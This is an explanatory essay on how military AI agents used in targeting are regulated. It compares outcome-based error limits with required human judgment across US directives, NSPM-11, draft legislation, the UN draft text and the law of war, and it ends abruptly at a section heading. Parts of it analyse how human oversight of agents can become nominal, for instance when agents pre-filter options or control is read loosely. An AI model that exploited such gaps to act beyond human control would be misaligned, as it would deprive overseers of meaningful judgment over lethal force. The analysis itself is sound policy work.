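# Measured reliability or required human judgment: two standards for military AI agents

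## Military agents, targeting and the law of war in brief

Armed forces have begun to use AI agents, systems that work through a task in several steps without instructions for each one, in intelligence, planning and target selection. Governments, officers and scholars disagree about what should make such a system acceptable. Some would let an agent do a job if its measured errors and effects stay within a set limit, while others hold that a person must exercise judgment over certain decisions however well the agent performs. The disagreement matters most when an agent performs well, because both sides would reject one that performs poorly.

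The US military already uses AI to support targeting on a large scale, mainly through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence feeds for commanders. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. Maven as a whole is not an agent, but the Pentagon is now building agents on top of it.

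### What a military agent is

A language model is a program that produces text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own, it answers a request and stops. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how engineers turn a model into an agent by adding tools (such as databases, search and links to sensors), a memory of earlier steps, and a control loop called the orchestration layer. On each pass through the loop, the model reads the situation, plans a step, calls a tool and examines the result. If the goal is still unmet, it repeats the loop.

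A military agent is an AI system that uses tools and data to pursue a military task over several steps. Most of the agents discussed here run on a language model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often confuse: the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and loop), and the deployed system (several agents, their human operators and the organization around them). A commander can infer rather little about the deployed system from a good test score for the model.

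The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes the Phalanx as a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles that have got past a fleet's other defenses. It directly controls the use of force, which many language-model agents do not. But its designers set its narrow task in advance, and nobody can ask it in plain English to look for something else. Davidovic gives the example of a commander who suspects that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent to find out which. The agent could search all the available feeds, pick out a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing on three cameras, and return a probable answer with its reasoning. With older systems, someone had to foresee the goal and program it before deployment.

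An agent can also interpret sensor data before an analyst sees it, whereas software that only displays information leaves the interpretation to the analyst. Suppose a radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera tracker puts it at 38. A simple display shows both readings, or the one with the higher confidence score. An agent can infer that the two sensors are following the same vehicle from different angles and merge the readings. The analyst then sees one vehicle and may never learn that the sensors disagreed. The merger will usually be right, but when it is wrong, the error is already in the picture when the analyst first sees it.

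### One targeting cycle

An older edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides the pursuit of a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. A force must find something, identify it, weigh whether and how to attack it, decide, strike, and review the result. The steps can overlap, and the sequence may have to fit into minutes.

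Suppose a drone glimpses what may be a truck-mounted rocket launcher outside a town. The search began earlier, when staff chose where to point their sensors. An agent could take over much of that work. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains the shared operational picture for a group of warships and chooses for itself which ship, aircraft or allied network to query next to fill a gap.

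Staff now have to establish what the truck is and exactly where it is. They turn more sensors on it and keep it in view; if they lose it, they may have to start over. An agent could draft the intelligence assessment at this stage. In Davidovic's example, an agent connects a written report of enemy vehicles near a tree line at dusk with odd heat readings from the night before and flags a likely threat, without an analyst having labeled either item.

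Next, staff assess the attack. They estimate the harm to civilians, check the list of places that forces may not strike and the rules of engagement (a state's orders on when its military may use force), and choose a weapon to produce the effect they want. An agent could propose the plan. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a lead agent gives supply questions to one subagent, strike options to a second and intelligence collection to a third, then combines their answers into courses of action. Someone with authority to engage then approves the attack, rejects it or waits for more information.

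The strike begins with a last confirmation that the target is hostile and an order to the weapon's operator. An agent could replace that operator if engineers connected it to the weapon. It would release the weapon through a tool call, much as it queries a database, so a permission setting can be all that keeps an advisory agent from firing. Afterwards, staff use sensors to check the site and judge whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it. An agent could draft this review too, but a force that relied on the draft would depend on the agent for evidence of its own mistakes.

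The US program Agent Network belongs mainly in the earlier part of this cycle. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon unveiled it on June 25, 2026. According to the Department of War's official release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the program's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on Palantir's work on Maven, and a newer company, Lumbra, supplies the technology that coordinates the agents.

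The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation, so the department has offered assurances of both human judgment and measured performance. However, the release gives no error figures and does not explain how a commander would check an option that arrived seconds after the underlying data.

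### Three legal duties

The law of war applies to an attack whether a person or a machine prepared it. Three of its duties matter most for targeting, and Davidovic quotes a UN draft text on autonomous weapons that lists all three.

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
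- Feasible precautions: attackers must take the practicable steps open to them to verify targets and spare civilians.

In the launcher example, distinction depends on whether the truck is a launcher. Proportionality depends on who is nearby and how much the launcher matters to the fighting. Precautions apply throughout the cycle and might mean a second drone pass, a smaller weapon or an hour's delay. An agent's output can affect all of these judgments, even when a human gives the order. Lawyers disagree about how far the duties require careful conduct and how far they require a result, so a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful.

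### What an error rate is a share of

In targeting, a false positive is a civilian or civilian object that a system wrongly marks as a lawful target, which can lead to the deaths of people whom the law protects. A false negative is a lawful target that the system misses, such as a launcher that remains free to fire on soldiers or a town. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If an agent needs stronger evidence before it marks anything, it will mark fewer civilians and miss more launchers.

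An error rate is the share of a system's decisions of a stated kind that are wrong, so it is meaningless unless the kind is specified. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. It marks 90 of the military vehicles and 99 of the civilian ones as targets. Investigators later establish what every vehicle was. Each of the following figures correctly describes this performance.

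| Errors counted | As a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions | All vehicles examined | 109 ÷ 10,000 | 1.1% |
| Civilian vehicles marked as targets | All civilian vehicles | 99 ÷ 9,900 | 1% |
| Military vehicles missed | All military vehicles | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Civilian vehicles marked as targets | All vehicles marked as targets | 99 ÷ 189 | 52% |

A manufacturer could advertise this agent as 98.9 percent accurate, yet a commander who struck everything on its list would hit more civilian vehicles than military ones. When nearly all traffic is civilian, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct identifications. On a front line where half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same agent would mark 4,500 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, so only about 1 percent of its list would be wrong. Because the mix of traffic differs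 between battlefields, a rate measured on one can be badly misleading on another.

In the reference case, a thought experiment that brings the two views into direct conflict, tests show that an agent makes half as many wrongful targeting errors as the best human team. The meaning of that result depends on whether errors are counted per attack or in total. If the team wrongly strikes civilians in 4 of every 100 attacks and the agent does so in 2, the agent is safer per attack. But agents also raise the number of attacks that a force can prepare. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, put Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. If attacks grew in the same proportion, 100 attacks with 4 wrongful strikes would become 500 attacks with 10. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what the additional attacks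 achieve, which the error rate does not measure.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe how much control a person has over a weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the Pentagon's own categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets itself while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone activates it.

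These phrases describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision on each engagement, which puts a human in the loop. The most autonomous category long predates language models. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself.

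This vocabulary is a poor fit for agents that don't operate weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers only weapons, and most of the agents that armed forces have publicly described are not weapons, though classified programs may differ. Agent Network gives options to commanders. US Army Cyber Command has mapped out a network-defense team of agents, with roles such as network analyst, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Agents are also spreading quickly. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defense intelligence security official told Defense One that there is enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but acknowledged that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

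Some officers consider AI safe when it only advises. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew a critical distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. He thinks it matters most whether commanders and operators retain appropriate judgment over the use of force.

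Davidovic doubts that the line holds. How intelligence is merged and analyzed often explains why a force hit one target and spared another, so an agent that does this work has shaped the outcome before the commander sees any options. A commander who approves one of three proposed strikes has made a decision, but the agent chose which three to propose, and the commander may never have seen a fourth option or the report that cast doubt on the first.

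The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend its autonomous-weapons directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the extension would be a "big change" in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

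## Two kinds of standard and how current rules combine them

An outcome standard permits a system if its measured errors and effects stay within a set limit. The regulator must specify the task, which errors count, what total they are measured against, the limit, and the test conditions. One example is "at most 4 wrongful strikes on civilians per 100 attacks, measured in trials that resemble the intended battlefield". A requirement that "the system must be safe" would need such figures to qualify. The limit can also be comparative, such as "no more errors than the best human team". Both forms apply the same test whether a human or an AI agent makes the decision, so a human team could fail it and an agent could pass.

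A human-involvement requirement is a rule that a person must take a specified part in a decision, whatever the system's measured performance. The person might choose every target, approve the agent's choices, watch with the power to stop an attack, or set the area and duration in advance and then leave the weapon to operate alone. A serious requirement also covers the person's circumstances, especially how much time and information they have, because otherwise an officer could comply by approving a target every ten seconds without reading anything.

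### Four positions on one case

People who support the same rule today may do so for different reasons, and their reasons determine what they will want once agents improve. There are four main positions.

- Outcomes alone: a force may use any arrangement that stays within the error limit, with or without a person in it.
- Humans for now: a person must take part because people currently catch mistakes that machines make. If good evidence showed that they no longer did, the requirement would lapse.
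- Humans regardless: a person must take part even if that raises the error rate. The reason lies outside the outcomes, for example in the dignity of the people under attack or the need for someone to answer for their deaths.
- Both conditions: a person must take part, and the whole arrangement must also stay within an error limit. Success on one count cannot make up for failure on the other.

"Humans for now" combines an outcome view with a factual belief about present machines. Its supporters can vote for years alongside people who want human judgment regardless of results, and the two groups may not notice that they disagree until an agent performs better alone.

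That moment comes sooner in the reference case, where wrongful strikes occur in 2 of every 100 attacks by the agent and 4 of every 100 by the best human team. These figures aren't enough to determine what all four positions imply, because the case doesn't specify the agent's rate when a person reviews its work. A reviewer who caught one of the two wrongful strikes would lower the rate to about 1 in 100, but one who caught neither and sometimes ordered attacks that the agent advised against could raise it. Suppose that the rate with a reviewer is 3 in 100 and the limit is 4 in 100.

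| Position | May the agent act alone (2 in 100)? | May it act with a reviewer (3 in 100)? | What would change the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | Yes | Yes | A stricter limit or worse test results |
| Humans for now | Yes | Yes, but the reviewer serves no purpose | Evidence that reviewers bring the rate below 2 |
| Humans regardless | No | Yes | Nothing about error rates |
| Both conditions | No | Yes | A rate above 4 with the reviewer, which would rule out that arrangement too |

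On these figures, anyone who insists on the reviewer accepts one more wrongful strike in every 100 attacks. People who want both conditions accept that increase only if the rate stays within the limit. The principle of those who want humans regardless sets no limit, although the law of war would still apply. If the reviewer instead lowered the rate to 1 in 100, the moral conflict would largely disappear, and the remaining objections to a reviewer would concern speed and cost.

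Which limit is chosen matters as much as which position is taken. With a limit of 3 in 100, the agent would pass and the best human team would fail. Someone who supports judging by outcomes alone would then have to stop that team from attacking without the agent's help. Many people who like outcome standards for machines may hesitate to apply them to soldiers.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This design requirement does not specify when people exercise that judgment or how much of it is appropriate.

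The directive also sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, including those with a human out of the loop. A commander who studies an area, sets such a weapon's limits and launches it may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody looks at the individual targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise concluded that the requirement for human judgment does not require a human in the loop.

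Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's provisions for weapons that choose their own targets.

Alongside the human element, the directive contains the outline of an outcome standard. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must also keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and must break off or seek more input from its operator if it cannot. The Pentagon's research and engineering chief oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive itself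 sets none. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and other officials must decide what level is acceptable.

For weapons that need senior approval, the directive in form takes the "both conditions" position. Three top officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before deployment. At the second review, they verify that its controls, training and procedures have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment, and that testers have assessed its reliability in realistic conditions. A weapon should fail the review if it lacks either room for human judgment or good test results, however well it meets the other condition. If the agent in the reference case controlled a weapon, it could pass, but only if officials also found a suitable human role. Since that role can end at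 launch, the human condition may be the easier one to meet.

The directive does not explain why it requires human judgment. Its signers could have wanted that requirement only until AI agents are shown to be reliable enough, or however reliable they become.

An outcome standard also depends on what counts as an error, and the directive's definition has a weakness. It defines an unintended engagement mainly as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. On a narrow reading, this was not an unintended engagement, because the operators hit the building they meant to hit. The definition also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so a broader reading might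 include the strike. But a program office that counted only departures from the commander's intent would miss errors that an agent introduced while helping to form that intent.

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities as well as agents that are not weapons. Even when an agent supplies information to a weapon, the weapon may count as only semi-autonomous, in which case it does not need the senior review. Software can find, track, identify and prioritize potential targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, provided that an operator decides which ones to engage. An agent could therefore reduce a thousand possible targets to a ranked list of ten, and the weapon would still not need the review if an operator chose from the list.

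Other weapons are exempt from the senior review because of their purpose. The main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons fire at objects rather than people. The Phalanx gun qualifies when a sailor supervises it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the underlying policy on human judgment. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions or targets can trigger a new review. That could be a burden for weapons built on language models, because developers replace those models often.

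Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and found that it did not radically change the original 2012 policy. A congressional watchdog also found that Pentagon weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reported for NPR in October.

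The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the American phrase alongside the British one, "appropriate human oversight", which comes from a defense ministry publication of November 2024. Oversight suggests watching a process, while judgment suggests making a decision in it. Either word, when qualified by "appropriate", could cover a wide range of practices.

### The Anthropic dispute

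In early 2026 human involvement became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

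Anthropic's objection to the weapons rested mainly on present reliability. In a public statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He allowed that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defense, but said they would need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. This is the "humans for now" position, because an objection on principle would apply to better models too.

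The safeguards also left much military work unrestricted. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If so, Anthropic's model was already close to the use of force, though people still made the final decisions.

The two sides could have agreed about the reliability of current models and still been in dispute, because they also disagreed about who should judge it. Anthropic wanted to keep a limit in its contract until it was satisfied that the models were reliable enough, while the Pentagon wanted the law and its own policies to be the only limits. The term "fully autonomous" caused further trouble because the directive has no such category. Its only categories are semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which may or may not have an operator who can override them. Just Security argued in July that the Pentagon's push to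 put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is.

### The June memorandum and the missing update

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It applies to all AI in the national security agencies, including agents that only advise, and so reaches much further than Directive 3000.09. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Two of the definitions matter most here:

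- Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Controllability is the ability to keep watch on how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed".

Reliability describes outcomes, though the memorandum sets no figure for it. Controllability is considerably weaker than the human-involvement requirement its name suggests. The definition does not require that a person do the monitoring or that any correction come before an attack. For example, a force could claim to control its agent if it reviewed the agent's strikes every evening and adjusted the software overnight.

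The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment". It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting obligations under US law, and it accuses rival states of using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight". But a person can be responsible for a system without taking part in its decisions. Under these definitions alone, the agent in the reference case could act by itself, so any stricter requirement for human involvement has to come from elsewhere. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive repeats, do call on personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI generally. These principles are among the guidelines that Pentagon projects are supposed to follow.

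The memorandum is also relevant to disputes like the one with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without government approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to limited waivers. These rules let the government decide when an agent is good enough.

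The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, although the department could have issued one without announcing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons.

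A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. These dangers are separate, because a revision could strengthen the tests while shrinking the human role. Someone who judges systems only by their outcomes might welcome such a revision.

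Two former officials were calmer. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum was not "a dramatic break" and emphasized the right things about testing and controllability. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, also saw more continuity than change. He told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first in its weapons, but that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of humans into law.

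A good argument supports that division of labor. A force has its own reasons to avoid weapons that malfunction, whereas a human role may slow it down and bring no military benefit. The argument is weaker for errors that harm only civilians, because a weapon that hits every launcher and also some farm trucks may look reliable to the unit that fires it.

### The Senate's draft defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 on June 10. According to Liang, the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a stronger requirement than the directive's, because operators can fail to use judgment even when a weapon is designed to allow it.

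The draft would also apply to more than weapons. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would cover agents that propose strike options, which the current directive does not cover.

Liang notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. The draft would make it more specific by listing features: supervision by operators, ways to intervene or end an engagement, manual control as a fail-safe, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. These would help an attentive operator and, later, an investigator. But the list describes equipment and does not establish how long an operator should spend on a target or what the operator should know about it. NOTUS also observes that the bill does not detail what human judgment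 would involve.

A measure from Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy pilot, added a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to a fear of civilian casualties "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". This concern is about accountability, so a lower error rate would not remove it.

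The draft also strengthens the outcome standard. It would put the senior review into law and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive opponents. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, the kind of record needed to measure error rates. Yet the administration's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave too little money for the measurements an outcome standard depends on.

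Only one provision clearly takes the "humans regardless" position. The draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however well the system performs. It would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

For conventional weapons, the draft is quite open to autonomy. It largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable". The senators evidently see required human judgment as compatible with rapid adoption.

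None of this was law by mid-October. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill in July over the war with Iran, not over AI. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22, as Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House version has less detail on autonomy and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate text was still the committee's version on October 15, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

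### The UN draft text

*Rolling text* (2025) comes from the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts who negotiate about lethal autonomous weapon systems under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The version of December 18, 2025 records provisional agreement, and nothing in it is final until states have agreed on everything. The group adopted a consensus report in September 2026, ahead of the convention's Review Conference in November.

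The December draft concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, so it leaves out agents that only advise. States could use the weapons it covers only in accordance with the law of war, and could not use them at all if unable to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as that law requires.

The key paragraph begins by saying that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The words "to ensure" make human judgement a means to compliance, above all with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A drafter who wanted humans involved regardless of whether they improved compliance could have written only that a human must decide on every attack.

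A government that wants no new legal standard can make a fair case from this wording. A separate paragraph of the draft already limits these weapons to lawful use. If human control is only a way to achieve that, a state that complied with the law by other means would not be in breach. On this reading, the paragraph on human control is a factual claim about present machines, and it would become less relevant as they improved. The agent in the reference case would be an early candidate for an exception.

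But the paragraph states that human judgement is needed, with no exception for cases where testing shows otherwise. Other passages suggest why. The draft says that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It also says that states should take measures to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". If the law requires a person to make that assessment, an agent cannot comply on the person's behalf, however accurate it is. Human judgement would then be an indispensable means to compliance.

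The remaining measures fit either reading. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. They should also test it in realistic simulations and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander could satisfy most of this list before launch. Like the US directive, the draft combines human involvement with testing, but it sets no maximum error rate and does not require a human to approve each target.

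The measures are also weaker than the prohibitions. The draft forbids the use of weapons that cannot comply with the law, but it only recommends, with the word "should", that states ensure human judgement through the listed measures. How much the key paragraph adds to existing law therefore depends on what that law already requires of the person who orders an attack.

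## Whether the law of war asks for careful conduct or for a result

Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct, which require a certain effort, from obligations of result, which require bringing about or avoiding a stated outcome. A doctor who treats a patient competently has met an obligation of conduct even if the patient dies. A courier who guarantees delivery by noon breaches an obligation of result if the package arrives at one o'clock, however hard the courier tried. An outcome standard would be a natural way to enforce the law of war if that law contained only obligations of result. But if its duties concern conduct, a low error rate may be good evidence that a force complied, but it can't be the whole test.

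The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, explained the distinction in Bosnia v. Serbia, its 2007 judgment on the 1995 massacres at Srebrenica. It held that the duty to prevent genocide is "one of conduct and not one of result". A state must use all means reasonably available, but need not succeed. The court found that Serbia had breached this duty because it had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces and did nothing to stop them. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could have prevented the killings. However, the court awarded no compensation for the breach, because it could not conclude that Serbian action would have averted the genocide.

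The judgment also holds that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place, so a duty can concern effort and still depend partly on an outcome. This is relevant to whether a reckless strike that happens to harm no civilians breaches the law of war.

### What each article prohibits

The main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, describes its rules on precautions in attack as customary law, which binds all states.

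The duty of distinction in Article 48 governs where the parties "direct" their operations, and so concerns where they aim an attack. Soldiers who aim at a rocket launcher and kill a passerby have still directed the attack at a military objective, so Article 48 does not prohibit every attack that kills a civilian.

Article 51 prohibits making civilians "the object of attack" and using violence mainly to spread terror. Both rules chiefly concern intention. The article also bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. An attacker who wishes civilians no harm can still violate this ban by firing blindly.

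The rule of proportionality, in the same article, depends on a forecast because it concerns the harm that "may be expected" from an attack. Unforeseeable deaths therefore do not make an attack disproportionate, and an attack can be unlawful even if all the civilians it endangered escape.

Article 52 gives civilian objects similar protection. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If attackers doubt whether a school or house is in military use, they must presume that it is not. Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people. These presumptions govern how attackers act when uncertain, so they concern the quality of a decision as well as its result.

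Articles 51 and 52 can also be read more strictly. Suppose soldiers fire at a well-drilling truck that they sincerely take for a launcher. They have made a civilian object the object of attack, and on the strict reading their state has breached the treaty even if the mistake was reasonable. On the other reading, the attack is judged by what the soldiers reasonably believed about the target. The wording allows both readings, but the second fits better with Article 57, which requires states to verify targets only as far as feasible, so a state can meet that duty and still sometimes make mistakes.

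Article 57 contains the clearest obligations of conduct. The armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations. When they attack, they must also:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimize incidental civilian harm;
- refrain from an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm, and cancel or suspend it if such harm or a mistaken target becomes apparent;
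- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, if several would bring a similar military advantage.

The ban on weapons that nobody can aim properly is the closest the law of war comes to an outcome standard. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, considers a weapon's reliability, accuracy and predictability critical to that ban. Test results can therefore help show that a weapon is unlawful before anyone uses it. But the ban sets no maximum error rate, and a weapon that passes its tests can still be used in an unlawful attack.

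### What a commander could have known

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A second drone pass may be feasible on a quiet afternoon but not while the launcher is preparing to fire on a town. According to the ICRC, commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. They must also do everything feasible to get the information they need and keep it current until they launch the attack.

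Lawyers often apply these duties using the reasonable-commander test. They ask whether a reasonable commander, in the same position and with the same information, could have made the same decision. The test excludes hindsight, so a fact discovered after the attack does not make it unlawful. But a sincere belief is not enough if a reasonable commander would have checked it first.

Agents make it harder to judge what information was available to a commander. Suppose an agent reads 400 reports and discards one that describes the suspected launcher as a drilling rig. The commander sees only the agent's conclusion. The discarded report was probably reasonably available if the commander could have found it by asking the agent one question. If an analyst would have needed two days to find it during a fast-moving battle, a reasonable commander might have gone ahead without it.

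Test results are also part of the information available to a commander. A commander who knows from testing that an agent often misidentifies vehicles at dusk can't reasonably treat the identifications it makes at dusk as settled.

### A careful strike and a reckless one

In a hypothetical strike, a unit's staff follow a suspected launcher for three hours with two drones. They match its shape and heat to those of a known model, check the list of protected places, wait for a bus to leave and choose a small warhead. They don't know that a family of four is sheltering in a drainage pipe under the road. The strike destroys the launcher and kills the family.

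An officer receives an agent's list of suspected military vehicles and orders a strike on the first entry without opening the video. The strike is not urgent, a drone is already overhead, and the road carries civilian traffic. The vehicle turns out to be an army truck, and the strike kills only soldiers.

The careful strike is lawful because its target was a military objective, the staff had no reason to expect that the attack would kill civilians, and they took the precautions available to them. If the vehicle had been a drilling rig that closely resembled a launcher, the staff would still pass the reasonable-commander test, but their state would have no excuse under the strict reading of Article 52.

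The reckless strike breaches Article 57 because the officer skipped a feasible check. It may also have been indiscriminate if the officer had no real idea what the vehicle was. Article 57 requires planners to verify a target before they attack, and does not make that duty conditional on later harm. This weakens any analogy a defender could draw with Serbia's duty, which depended on genocide actually occurring, to argue that a failure to take precautions also requires a victim. In practice, though, a breach that by luck has no victim will seldom reach a court.

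An outcome standard that counted only civilian deaths would get both cases wrong, recording four deaths against the careful staff and none against the reckless officer. Its supporters can reasonably reply that luck averages out over the hundreds of strikes to which such standards apply. But averaging doesn't remove differences between battlefields. Suppose one unit fights where 98 of every 100 vehicles are military and fires at every vehicle without checking, so it wrongly strikes 2 in 100. Another unit, in a crowded town, checks every target thoroughly and still wrongly strikes 3 in 100. A limit of 2 in 100 would pass the reckless unit and fail the careful one.

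A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing units that work in similar conditions, or by judging the harm each strike was likely to cause. Judging likely harm would count against the reckless officer and bring the outcome standard much closer to the law. But the law also requires the officer to reduce the risk as far as practicable, and a low risk does not show that the officer did so.

### The bombing of Mekele

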